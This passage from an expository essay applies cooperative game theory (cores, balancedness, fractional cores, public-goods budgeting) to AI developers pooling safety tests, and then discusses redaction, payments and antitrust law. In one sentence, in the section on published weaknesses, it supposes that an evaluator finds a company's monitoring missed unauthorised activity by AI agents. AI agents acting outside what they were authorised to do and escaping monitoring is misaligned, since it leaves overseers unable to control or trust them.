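Stability can also depend on a tie. In *Payoffs-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2004) give a game in which each of three players gets 1 alone. A pair can raise one member's payoff to 2, but the other then gets at most 1. The grand coalition can divide a total of 3. The only core point is (1, 1, 1), yet a pair and a lone player could reach (1, 2, 1), which the grand coalition cannot match. No fixed weights work here either. The outcome is stable only because the member who stays at 1 gains nothing by helping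 its partner.

### An exact condition

Predtetchinski and Herings closed the gap in 2004 by letting the weights depend on the payoff vector under consideration. For each x, a rule Π specifies a set Π(x) of permitted weights. Each p in Π(x) lists weights p(S) for every coalition S. The permitted sets must be convex, so that any average of two permitted lists is also permitted, and they must contain their limits as x changes. The game is Π-balanced if, for every x, every p in Π(x) and all non-negative intensities λ(S),

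Σ λ(S) p(S) = p(N), and x ∈ V(S) whenever λ(S) > 0, together imply x ∈ V(N).

An NTU game has a non-empty core if and only if it is Π-balanced for some rule Π of this kind. This holds under conditions on the sets V(S) similar to those set out earlier.

In Billera's game, a suitable rule makes whichever of players 1 and 2 has the lower payoff contribute more to their pair. At (2, 0, 0), player 2 therefore runs out of time first. Player 1 must spend its remaining time alone or with player 3, where it can get only 0 rather than 2. These coalitions therefore cannot all attain (2, 0, 0), and the condition no longer requires the grand coalition to attain it. The same reasoning applies to every vector with unequal positive payoffs for players 1 and 2. When the two payoffs are equal, the pair can give each player at most 1, which the grand coalition can match.

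In *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007) interpret the weights as rates at which payoffs could be transferred between members. When members can transfer money, the rate is always one for one. Scarf and Billera kept the rates fixed even in games where such transfers may be impossible, while the exact condition lets them vary from one payoff vector to another.

The exact condition has limited use as a practical test. To prove that every game with a non-empty core satisfies it, Predtetchinski and Herings start from a core point x* and build the rule around it. For each coalition, they raise or lower its members' payoffs in x and x* by equal steps until both reach the limit of what the coalition can attain. They then choose weights that give the two resulting points the same weighted sum, which is always possible because neither point can be better for every member.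 Anyone who doesn't already know a core point, and so needs the test, must guess a suitable rule. In the developers' game it is usually better to try Scarf's condition first, and to search for core points directly if it fails.

### Fixed payoffs and shared rankings

In a hedonic game, each coalition has a single fixed payoff vector, so players only have to rank the coalitions they could join. The three-developer example is a hedonic game. An outcome divides the developers into separate coalitions, and it is in the core if no group of developers would all prefer forming a coalition together to staying in their current ones.

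Conflicting preferences do not by themselves cause a cycle. Biró and Fleiner, in *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, give an example with six people. A, B, C and D can play bridge, while C, D and E can play poker. C prefers poker and D prefers bridge. Either game is stable once it is under way, because C refuses to leave poker for bridge and D refuses to leave bridge for poker. Two developers who disagree about which of two pools to join might similarly end up in either one. In the three-developer example, no such refusal stops the switching, because every pair includes a member who would rather be with the developer left out.

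*Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, 2001) gives two conditions that rule out cycles in hedonic games. The stronger one requires every non-empty group of players to have a top coalition. This is a coalition within the group that each of its members likes at least as much as any other coalition they could form within that group.

If every group of players has a top coalition, a stable outcome is easy to construct. A top coalition of all the players forms first. Its members cannot do better elsewhere, so none of them will join a blocking coalition. A top coalition of the remaining players forms next, and this continues until nobody is left. Any coalition that tried to block the result would have to include someone from one of these top coalitions. The members whose top coalition formed earliest already have the best outcome available among the players who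 were left at that stage, so they would refuse.

The condition holds whenever all the players rank coalitions by one shared list. Within any group of players, the highest coalition on the list that they can form is then the best one for everyone in that coalition. A shared list also rules out cycles. Each new coalition takes at least one member from the coalition before it, and that member would only move to a coalition higher on the list. Each coalition therefore ranks above the last, so the players can't return to an earlier one.

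Suppose that joint tests benefit both partners equally. Developers 1 and 2 get 3 each if they work together, developers 2 and 3 get 2.5 each, and developers 3 and 1 get 2 each. A full pool gives everyone 1.9. Developers 1 and 2 form a stable pair because neither has any reason to leave, but developer 3 tests alone and gains nothing. Shared rankings prevent cycles but don't ensure that everyone is included. To ensure that, the full pool would have to be worth at least 3 to each developer.

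This game also fails Scarf's condition, because the three pairs jointly allow (2, 2.5, 2), which the grand coalition cannot provide. The lopsided game at g = 2.2 is balanced but has no top coalition, because each developer's favourite partner prefers someone else. Sönmez and colleagues show that, in general, their conditions neither imply Scarf's nor follow from it.

The core can be empty even under some apparently strong restrictions on preferences. This can happen in anonymous games, where players care only about how many members their coalition has. It can also happen in additively separable games, where each player assigns a number to every possible partner and values a coalition by adding up the numbers of its members.

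Developers are more likely to rank possible groups the same way if they mainly share findings than if they share expert time, because they may then all prefer the group that finds the most. Exposure to competitors also makes their rankings differ. For example, two companies could value a third company's tests equally, but only one of them might compete with it closely enough to worry about showing it an unreleased model.

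### The fractional core

When the core is empty, a weaker kind of stability is always available. The fractional core keeps the requirement that no coalition can block, but it does not require the grand coalition to attain the payoffs by itself. A payoff vector x belongs to the fractional core if

- for some balanced family, x ∈ V(S) for every coalition S with a positive intensity; and
- no coalition can give each of its members strictly more than x does.

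Bludov and Musin show that every NTU game has a non-empty fractional core, a result that follows from Scarf's original proof. The edge point with balanced labels used in that proof is in the fractional core whether or not the game is balanced. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can attain every point in the fractional core, and the fractional core and the ordinary core are the same.

For the three developers, (2, 2, 2) is in the fractional core whenever g is below 2. The three pairs, each at half intensity, form a balanced family, and each pair can give both its members at least 2. No coalition can give all its members more than 2, because one developer in every pair gets exactly 2, the full pool gives less than 2, and a developer alone gets 0. (2, 2, 2) is also the only fractional-core point in this range, because the other balanced families lead only to outcomes that some pair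 blocks.

This does not give the developers a plan they could carry out, because with g below 2 the grand coalition cannot provide (2, 2, 2) using the options in the game. Biró and Fleiner interpret the result more concretely, using the intensities themselves, by imagining players who take part in several activities at once. If an activity runs at less than full intensity, at least one of its members does not want to expand it, because other activities it likes at least as much fill the rest of its time. In the half-time scheme, developer 1 might want more time with developer 2. Developer 2 refuses, because it would have to give up time with developer 3, whose test it values more. For the same reason, developer 3 turns down developer 2, and developer 1 turns down developer 3.

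If only pairs and single players matter, as in the roommate problem, there is always a stable scheme in which each pair works full-time, half-time or not at all. Tan first proved this, and it also follows from Scarf's work. Larger coalitions can require a finer division. In one of Biró and Fleiner's examples with six players, the only solution runs three groups of three at half intensity and three pairs at a quarter. They extend the example to 3n players, with some activities at an intensity of 2⁻ⁿ. A red team could hardly do anything useful in such small fractions of its time.

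### Splitting staff between partners

Suppose the developers can actually split their staff, so that each works half-time with each partner and all three pairs operate at once. If payoffs are proportional to time, each developer gets half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5. In the fractional core, each developer's payoff is only 2, because it must be one that every active coalition could provide to that developer at full intensity. It therefore excludes the extra benefit from the better partner.

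The arrangement is stable. If two developers left to work together full-time, one would rise from 2.5 to 3 but the other would fall to 2, so the second would refuse. No developer would leave to test alone, because it would get 0. The grand coalition cannot give everyone more than 2.5. Pair tests produce 5 for every two units of staff time, so the three developers can produce at most 7.5 in total, and moving time into a full pool worth less than 2 each would lower the total.

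Staff-splitting does not contradict the empty core, because it adds an option that the original game did not have. It also depends heavily on the assumption that half the time brings half the benefit. If half-time work brings a fraction f of the full payoff, each developer gets 3f + 2f = 5f. No pair leaves if 5f is at least 2, so f must be at least 0.4. Half a team might well do better than that if it finds the most obvious flaws first, but fixed set-up work would lower f. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's safeguards needed custom configurations, and a half-time tester would presumably need much the same preparation as a full-time one.

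A developer's exposure to a rival may not shrink either when the rival spends less time examining its model. Suppose that letting a partner examine a model lowers the developer's payoff by e, however many hours the partner works, and that the payoffs of 3 and 2 already include this loss. A developer that splits its staff between two partners takes the loss twice, so its payoff falls to 2.5 − e. If e exceeds 0.5, any two developers would rather work only with each other.

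The result also changes if only one pair can work at a time, perhaps because the pool has a single secure facility. If the developers took turns, with each pair working a third of the time, each developer would average 5/3, as in the cycle of changing partners. Any pair would block this if it could use a facility full-time after leaving, because its members would get 3 and 2. The rotation produces only 5 in total because one developer is always idle, compared with 7.5 when all three pairs work in parallel.

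Changing the length of the turns does not help. With a total of 5, at least one developer must get less than 2. That developer can get 2 by teaming up with the partner who gets 3 from their joint test. The partner will accept because it gets less than 3 from the pool. It could get 3 there only if its favourite pair worked all the time, and then there would be no rotation.

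## A common budget for tests that members value differently

The lopsided pair tests can be combined into a stable arrangement if the three developers can split their staff between partners. This is one case of a general result. In *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, J. Carlos Martínez Mori and Alejandro Toriello prove that a group that pools its resources and decides how much to devote to each of several projects always has a stable plan if no project harms any member. They wrote about public goods such as bus services. Treating safety tests as such projects is a modelling assumption, and the values that developers place on tests below are invented.

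In their opening example, three bus riders each pay $1. A long line can serve all three, while a short, cheap line can serve only riders 2 and 3. Rider 1 would like the agency to spend all $3 on the long line, but riders 2 and 3 could take their $2 and run frequent buses on the short one. A testing pool has the same problem if one expensive test suite covers every member's models and a cheaper one covers only some.

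### Resources, tests and values

Each developer brings a fixed amount of each resource, such as tester time or computing power. One unit of test j uses an amount aₖⱼ of resource k. A coalition S chooses a plan x, which lists a non-negative amount xⱼ of each test. It can afford the plan if, for every resource k,

Σⱼ aₖⱼ xⱼ ≤ the amount of resource k that the members of S bring.

If one unit of test j is worth vᵢⱼ to developer i, its payoff from the plan is

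vᵢ · x = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xⱼ.

V(S) contains the payoffs from every plan that S can afford, and all lower payoffs.

Every member benefits from the whole of each test, as with shared findings and test suites. The model can also include a week of red-teaming on one company's AI system, which that company values highly and the others value little or not at all.

The lopsided tests fit this model if the resources are the three developers' staff time and each developer has one unit. Each joint test uses one unit from each of its two partners and is worth nothing to the third developer. A lone developer cannot run any test, and a pair can run only its own, but the grand coalition can run all three at half size.

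### Why a stable plan exists when no test does harm

If no developer puts a negative value on any test, the game is balanced, and by Scarf's theorem its core is non-empty. To prove that it is balanced, take any balanced family of coalitions with intensities λ(S), and any payoff vector u that every coalition in the family can provide to its own members. Each of these coalitions then has an affordable plan x(S) that gives every member i at least uᵢ. The grand coalition needs one affordable plan that does this for everyone. Martínez Mori and Toriello combine the coalitions' plans in proportion to their intensities:

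x = Σ λ(S) x(S), summing over the coalitions in the family.

The grand coalition has enough resources for this plan. Running x(S) at intensity λ(S) uses at most a share λ(S) of the resources each member of S brings. Because the family is balanced, the shares λ(S) for all the coalitions a developer belongs to add up to one.

Developer i's payoff from the combined plan has two parts:

Σ λ(S) vᵢ · x(S) over the coalitions that contain i, plus Σ λ(S) vᵢ · x(S) over those that do not.

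The first part is an average of payoffs that are all at least uᵢ, so it is also at least uᵢ. The second part comes from tests that other coalitions planned without developer i. It cannot be negative, because no test has a negative value. Developer i therefore gets at least uᵢ, which completes the proof.

With the lopsided tests, combining the three pairs' plans in this way produces the half-time scheme described earlier. It gives each developer 2.5, more than the 2 that the proof requires.

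The developers do not have to agree about which tests matter. One could care only about cyberattacks and another only about biological weapons, and the pool would still have a stable plan. However, each developer must at worst be indifferent to the other tests.

### One harmful test

Martínez Mori and Toriello give a small example in which one member dislikes one of the projects. Applied to a testing pool, the example has three developers, who each bring one unit of budget, and two tests, A and B. Each unit of either test costs one unit of budget. Developers 1 and 2 value a unit of A at 2/3 and a unit of B at 1/3. Developer 3 also values a unit of B at 1/3, but values a unit of A at −2/3.

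Developers 1 and 2 can leave with their two units of budget, spend everything on A and get 4/3 each. They value the tests identically, so any plan is worth the same to both, and they will leave unless the full pool gives them at least 4/3. Suppose that the full pool buys t units of A and 3 − t units of B. Developers 1 and 2 then get

(2/3)t + (1/3)(3 − t) = 1 + t/3

each, which reaches 4/3 only if t is at least 1. Developer 3 gets

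−(2/3)t + (1/3)(3 − t) = 1 − t,

which is then at most 0. But developer 3 can get 1/3 by leaving and spending its own unit on B. Leaving some of the budget unspent does not help, because everyone would gain if the pool spent it on B. The core is therefore empty.

| Units of A | Units of B | Developers 1 and 2, each | Developer 3 | Who would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 together |
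| 2/3 | 7/3 | 11/9 | 1/3 | 1 and 2 together |
| 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

Between 2/3 and 1 unit of A, developer 3 would leave and so would the other two.

Although the core is empty, the developers here end up in two stable pools, whereas with the lopsided tests the empty core led to a cycle. Developers 1 and 2 run A together and developer 3 runs B alone. Their payoffs are 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, and no group can give all its members more. The grand coalition cannot copy this outcome because a pool's tests affect all its members, which would then include developer 3.

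This outcome depends on developer 3 escaping the harm from test A by leaving, which may not be realistic. If developers 1 and 2 publish an attack that works on everyone's models, developer 3 is harmed whether or not it belongs to their pool. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies choices that harm everyone, such as where to put a landfill. They argue that the usual definitions of the core make no sense for such choices, because a departing group's choice also affects the people outside it.

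The core can be empty even when the developers agree about nearly all the tests. Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that adding copies of test B can make the developers' values as similar as we like without changing the game. With a hundred copies of B, the developers would agree about 100 of the 101 tests, and the core would still be empty.

Restricting every pool's mix of tests could make the full pool stable. The general form of the theorem requires only that no plan that a coalition can carry out harms any developer on balance. Suppose the law requires every pool to run at least two units of B for each unit of A. Developer 3 then never loses overall, because two units of B make up for one of A. Developers 1 and 2 can now get only 8/9 each by leaving, so the plan that spends everything on B and gives each developer a benefit of 1 becomes stable.

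### Published weaknesses and exposed methods

A developer should normally benefit from a test that privately reveals a flaw in its own model. Harm is more likely when other people learn the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of an embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with access much like an employee's. The evaluator might discover that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by AI agents after the company had publicly vouched for the system. The paper warns that voluntary assessments can expose well-meaning companies to legal and reputational risks that companies avoid by staying out. Test A could be such an assessment if developer 3 has the weakest monitoring.

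A developer can also lose by supplying a test, since a test loses value once it leaks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026) points out that later models may be able to look up published solutions during a test, even if they never trained on them. A company that had spent years building a private test suite would lose more from a leak than a company that had none.

Redaction reduces some of these harms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and until they had approved its use, they could leave without any announcement. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A similar compromise is possible for test methods. *Does AI Help Cyber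 Attackers or Defenders* withholds its exploit instructions but offers other researchers controlled access to its test environments.

Timing and detail matter too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses what the two countries' AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts elsewhere, and places detailed evaluation methods and pre-release test results in a grey area. Sharing the results might damage an institute's relationship with a developer, though this is less likely after the model's release.

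But a rival's testers still know what they saw, even if the public report is redacted. In a pool of three, the other members might also work out which company an anonymous finding describes. The members also cannot guarantee that a confidential report will stay confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Redaction also does not reduce the delay a test causes or the staff time it takes.

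Redaction could make the pool stable without removing all the harm. In the example, reducing developer 3's loss from 2/3 to 1/3 per unit of A would be enough, as long as the other two valued the test as before. One unit of A and two of B would then give payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, and nobody could do better by leaving.

However, redaction may also remove details that the other members need. Suppose that developers 1 and 2 value the redacted test at only 1/2 but can still run the full version by themselves. They could get 4/3 by leaving, so to match that the pool would have to buy two units of the redacted test, leaving one unit of budget for B. Developer 3 would get 1/3 from B, the same as it can get alone, so it would stay only if the redacted test did it no harm. If the others valued the redacted test any less, ending the harm would not be enough to keep all three in the pool. A redaction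 policy therefore has to remove the details that harm the tested company and keep those the other members need.

### Adding up favourite tests

Even when no test does harm, the developers can easily choose an unstable plan. This can happen when each member spends its own contribution on its favourite test, which is an obvious way to share a budget. Martínez Mori and Toriello show why with an example of two players and three goods. Suppose developers 1 and 2 each bring one unit of budget and value three tests as follows.

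| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Developer 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

If each developer pays for its favourite test, the pool runs one unit of A and one of B, and each developer gets a payoff of 1. If they spend both units of budget on C instead, each gets 4/3. The grand coalition therefore blocks the first plan, although neither developer would gain by leaving on its own. The core includes running only C and also running half a unit of A with one and a half units of C, which gives developer 1 a payoff of 1.5 and developer 2 a payoff of 1.

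The combined plan in the existence proof has the same weakness. It shows that the grand coalition can match any payoffs that every coalition in a balanced family can provide, but it may be able to do better. Larger pools can make the same mistake. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) gives an example in which half the members value one project at 3/5, the other half value a second at 3/5, and everyone values a third at 2/5. Splitting a budget of 1 equally between the two favourites gives each member 3/10, while spending it all on the third gives each 2/5.

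If there is only one resource, such as money, and every member contributes the same amount, the members can find a stable plan by choosing the one that maximises the product of their payoffs. In the two-developer example, the favourites give a product of 1, while C gives 16/9.

The plan x that maximises the product is stable. For any other plan y, the ratio of a developer's payoff under y to its payoff under x averages at most 1 across developers, because otherwise moving a little of the budget from x towards y would raise the product. If two of three developers could both gain by leaving with their two thirds of the budget, then with the whole budget they could run one and a half times as much of their plan, and both their ratios would exceed 3/2. The three ratios would then add up to more than 3 and average more than 1, which is impossible. The same argument works for any number of developers.

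Developers can use the product rule without a common unit of assurance, because doubling all of one developer's values doubles the product under every plan and leaves the best plan unchanged. But each developer must be able to say how much it values one test relative to another, for example twice as much, rather than only rank them.

When contributions differ, *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) raises each member's payoff to the power of its contribution before multiplying the payoffs together. The paper proves that if a member contributes an extra unit of money, total spending on projects that it values at all rises by at least one unit. A developer's money would therefore not replace what others were already spending on tests it finds useful.

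Developers could still gain by lying about their values, a problem that Fain and colleagues describe as free riding. Suppose three developers each contribute one unit to the budget. Developer 1 values test A at 1/3 and test B at 2/3, while the other two value A at 1 and B at 0. If everyone is honest, the product rule spends all three units on A, and developer 1 gets a payoff of 1. If developer 1 pretends that A is worthless to it, the rule moves one unit to B. Developer 1's true payoff rises to 4/3, and each of the others' payoffs falls from 3 to 2. Other developers would struggle to detect this lie, because a developer's need for a test depends on what it privately knows about its own models.

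### Diminishing returns, whole tests and leavers

The model assumes that doubling the amount of a test doubles its value, but later rounds of testing often find less than earlier ones. In a case study of Chicago's buses, Martínez Mori and Toriello find that the best-served quarter of riders get benefits orders of magnitude larger than everyone else's, partly, they think, because the model doesn't account for diminishing returns.

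The existence result still holds when returns diminish, as long as more testing never makes a developer worse off. With diminishing returns, a developer values the average of several plans at least as much as the average of its payoffs from those plans. The plans of its own coalitions therefore still give it at least uᵢ, and other coalitions' tests cannot reduce this. The product rule, however, can select a plan outside the core when returns diminish. In one common case, a project's benefit grows steadily with spending up to a cap and then stops growing. For this case, *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) gives an efficient method for approximating, as closely as desired, a type of market equilibrium known to lie in the core.

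Set-up costs are a more serious problem because they can make half a test worth much less than half of a whole one. In the extreme case, the pool has to run each test in full or not at all. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) note in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* that the core may not exist when projects are indivisible.

Maly (2023), in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty*, gives an example with three voters who share a budget of 15. As a testing pool, it has three developers who bring 5 each. Each pair has a joint test that costs 8 and is useful to both its members. Each developer also has a large test of its own that costs 5 and a small one that costs 2. A developer's payoff is the total cost of the tests that it finds useful. No test harms anyone, but every plan is unstable:

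- If the pool runs no joint test, each developer gets at most 7. Any two can leave with 10, run their joint test and get 8 each.
- The pool cannot afford two joint tests, so suppose it runs only the one for developers 1 and 2. It must also run developer 3's large test, because otherwise developer 3 gets at most 2 and can get 5 alone.
- The remaining 2 pays for only one small test, so developer 1 or developer 2 goes without one. Suppose that it is developer 1, which gets 8, while developer 3 gets at most 7. These two can leave with 10 and run their joint test and developer 1's small test, for payoffs of 10 and 8.

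If the developers could run part of a test, they could spend 5 on each joint test, and each developer would get 10. No pair could do better alone, because a pair's whole budget is 10. The instability in this example therefore comes entirely from having to run whole tests.

A testing pool can be stable even when each test must be funded in full or not at all. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that when voters elect a committee of fixed size and each wants as many approved candidates on it as possible, some committee is always in the core. This settled a long-standing open question. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers. The result carries over to a testing pool if every test costs the same, every developer contributes equally, and each developer cares only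 about how many of the chosen tests are useful to it. A pool could move closer to these conditions by splitting large tests into modules of similar cost, though the modules might not be equally useful.

The model also assumes that developers who leave get nothing from the tests that the remaining members run. This is odd for public goods, which are usually hard to keep from outsiders, but reasonable if the pool keeps its findings secret. If the pool publishes them, a developer may be able to leave, spend its own budget on its favourite test and still learn from the remaining members' tests.

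## Can assurance be traded, and would trade help?

So far, the developers in both running examples have had no way to pay one another. Real companies pay their rivals for many things, and the core can change a great deal once members of a testing pool can pay each other. The argument for leaving payments out has four premises, each partly right: money cannot replace testing, developers have no steady exchange rate between money and risk, nobody can pay compensation after a catastrophe, and competition law restricts deals between rivals.

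### Costs, competitive position and assurance

A developer's payoff from a pool combines what testing costs it, how testing affects its position in the market, and the assurance it gains.

Testing costs are the easiest of these to trade, since one company can pay another's testers or computing bill. Competitive position is only partly tradable. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose sales, which another company could in principle reimburse. But Askell and colleagues list advantages of being first that are harder to give back, such as early access to scarce researchers, data and hardware, or customers who find it costly to switch. They add that later entrants sometimes do better, partly because they can learn from the leader's research. So two companies might disagree about whether a delay did any harm, let alone how much.

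Assurance is the hardest benefit to trade because it rests on evidence about a particular model. If developer 1 has tested its model thoroughly, it cannot give half of its confidence in that model to developer 2, whose model may fail in other ways.

Non-transferable benefits differ from non-excludable ones. A benefit is non-excludable if its producer cannot stop others from enjoying it. A published defence against jailbreaks is non-excludable and a private report on one company's model is excludable, but neither lets a developer transfer its assurance to another. Developers can also pay one another over a non-excludable benefit, for instance by splitting the cost of research they will publish. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* gives a separate reason to rule out payments for some public goods, because society may want to distribute them by a principle other than free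 exchange. Its example is access to transport, and basic safety testing might be another.

### Buying testers and computing power

A payment does not make an untested model safer. If developer 2 leaves its model untested and accepts a million dollars instead, the model is as dangerous as before.

One objection is that money can transfer assurance indirectly, because developer 2 can spend the million on testing. It could hire an outside red team or rent more computing power for automated attacks. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists shared computing power among the ways for labs to work together, because it allows intensive testing and stops labs from neglecting safety for lack of resources.

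How much a payment helps depends on what it can buy. In the three-developer example, developer 1 values developer 2's red-teamers because they know its kind of model best. If only rivals employ such people, paying developer 1 helps little unless a rival agrees to lend them. Turning money into results also takes time.

Deals between rivals have their own costs. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models labs that could gain by sharing data and computing power. To share them, the labs must find complementary assets, agree on intellectual property, draft a contract without revealing secrets, and check that both sides comply. Kapelko assumes that these costs are high enough to make direct deals unprofitable, and proposes an intermediary that would charge a fee for arranging them. Such costs are one reason a payment might buy assurance worth much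 less than the amount paid.

### A steady exchange rate

People sometimes argue that payoffs cannot be transferable because companies value safety differently. The actual condition is weaker. Suppose that developer i's payoff is

uᵢ = fᵢ(x) + aᵢmᵢ,

where x describes the tests, fᵢ(x) is what they are worth to the developer, mᵢ is the net amount of money it receives, and aᵢ is a positive constant. The constants can differ between developers. Dividing each developer's payoff by its own aᵢ expresses everyone's payoff in money, and a payment then moves payoff one for one. Utility is transferable as long as each developer's own rate stays the same and everyone has enough money to make the payments.

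A group has transferable utility only if its members have a common scale for payments and can make them. Different preferences alone are not enough, as Amar (2026) points out in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, which analyses travellers who share a road network.

A steady exchange rate between money and risk is doubtful when the risk is severe. A company might accept a modest payment for a tiny increase in the chance of an accident, but refuse any sum for a large increase in the chance of a catastrophe. For small deals, such as a payment that covers a few weeks of testing and barely changes either company's finances or risks, treating the payment's value as proportional to its size should introduce little error.

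Even a steady rate would reflect only what a risk costs the company. Askell and colleagues cite a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Companies tend to invest too little in preventing harm to people who are not their customers, because they do not bear its full cost. The price two developers agree on for a test will usually leave out much of what the test is worth to the public.

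### Compensation after a catastrophe

Suppose developer 1 persuades developer 2 to accept a lighter test and promises to compensate it if there is an accident. The promise is worth little if the accident bankrupts developer 1, and nothing if the accident is so bad that money no longer matters.

Developer 1 could pay in advance instead. If the lighter test adds a 1% chance that developer 2 loses 50, developer 1 could pay it the expected loss of 0.5 now. But if the accident happened, the payment would cover almost none of developer 2's loss. Developer 2 should accept only if it is willing to bear the risk at that price and the two companies agree on the 1%, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of model. An advance payment is more useful if developer 2 spends it on reducing the risk.

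A promise that is worthless after a disaster can still make a disaster less likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race to build an extremely valuable AI system. The leading company chooses its level of safety s, the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with a payoff of 0. Greater safety slows the leader down. If its lead in capability is Δ, and companies regard a rival's victory as e times as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses s = Δ/e whenever this is below 1. For example, with a lead of 0.4 and e = 0.8, the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

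Now suppose that all the companies pledge a share τ of the winner's profits to good causes, and regard a donation as only d times as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level becomes

s = Δ/(λe), where λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

again up to a maximum of 1. If the companies pledge half the profits and d = 0.2, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.45, because there is less to gain by winning and a much better chance that there will be any profits at all.

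These numbers are invented, and the pledge pays good causes rather than rivals, so the model does not show that companies could pay one another to take fewer risks. The pledge also depends on the winner keeping its word. Bova and colleagues note that a company with such a powerful system might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. To encourage companies to join, they suggest a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor signs. A testing pool could use the same rule for payments into a common fund.

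### Competition law

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing and market division outright. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this more lenient treatment for qualifying joint research, which can include testing prototypes and exchanging research information. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output.

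Joint testing is therefore less risky under these rules than an agreement to slow down. The rules do not ban payments for testing as such, but paying a rival to delay a product is much riskier because it could look like a payment for less competition.

Antitrust law leaves companies unsure which kinds of collaboration are legal. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reported that by August the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security. It also cites testimony from the Frontier Model Forum's director that antitrust worries had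 kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. Felstead suggests that similar worries may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in their 2025 exercise.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would exempt exchanges of information and "assistance" that serve only to address certain serious AI risks. It defines assistance to include software, hardware, data, staff and other resources. Companies could therefore lend each other testers or computing power, though they would have to prove good faith if someone sued. The bill does not mention cash payments, and its exemption for exchanges does not cover price or cost information. This could complicate sharing a pool's costs fairly, because members would need to know those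 costs. An independent administrator could collect the figures and tell each member only what it owed.

Experts disagree about whether companies need such an exemption. The *Just Security* article, whose writers helped develop the proposal, argues that agency guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and that the existing research statute suits formal contracts better than quick exchanges between engineers. But a standing testing pool would probably have a formal contract anyway. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns but saw some value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using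 safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

In the autumn of 2026, the FTC's chair also questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A September lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both disputes concern slowdowns, not joint tests, but a cautious legal department might not rely on that difference.

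Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress and share the benefits with consumers, provided that the restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, including research that one party pays another to do. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. A pool of leading AI developers might exceed that limit, and its members would then have to justify the agreement under Article 101's exception.

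The EU has sent mixed signals about cooperation on AI. In September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them slow the most advanced development (Stanciuc 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The same month, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

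Competition law thus makes some payments risky, but it does not make payoffs non-transferable in general. Companies can probably share the cost of a test. They would find it much harder to compensate one another for lost market position, and that compensation may be most of what a reluctant member wants.

### How payments can break up a pool

Payments give more options to the full pool, but also to any group that might leave. The lopsided pair tests show how this can make a stable pool unstable. From here on, all payoffs are in money, so that developers can add them up and transfer them.

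Suppose the full pool gives each developer g = 2.2. Without payments, the pool is stable because one partner in every pair would drop to 2 by leaving. With payments, developers 1 and 2 can leave and run a joint test that gives them 3 and 2. Developer 1 then pays 0.4 to developer 2, which leaves them with 2.6 and 2.4, both more than 2.2. The other pairs can do the same.

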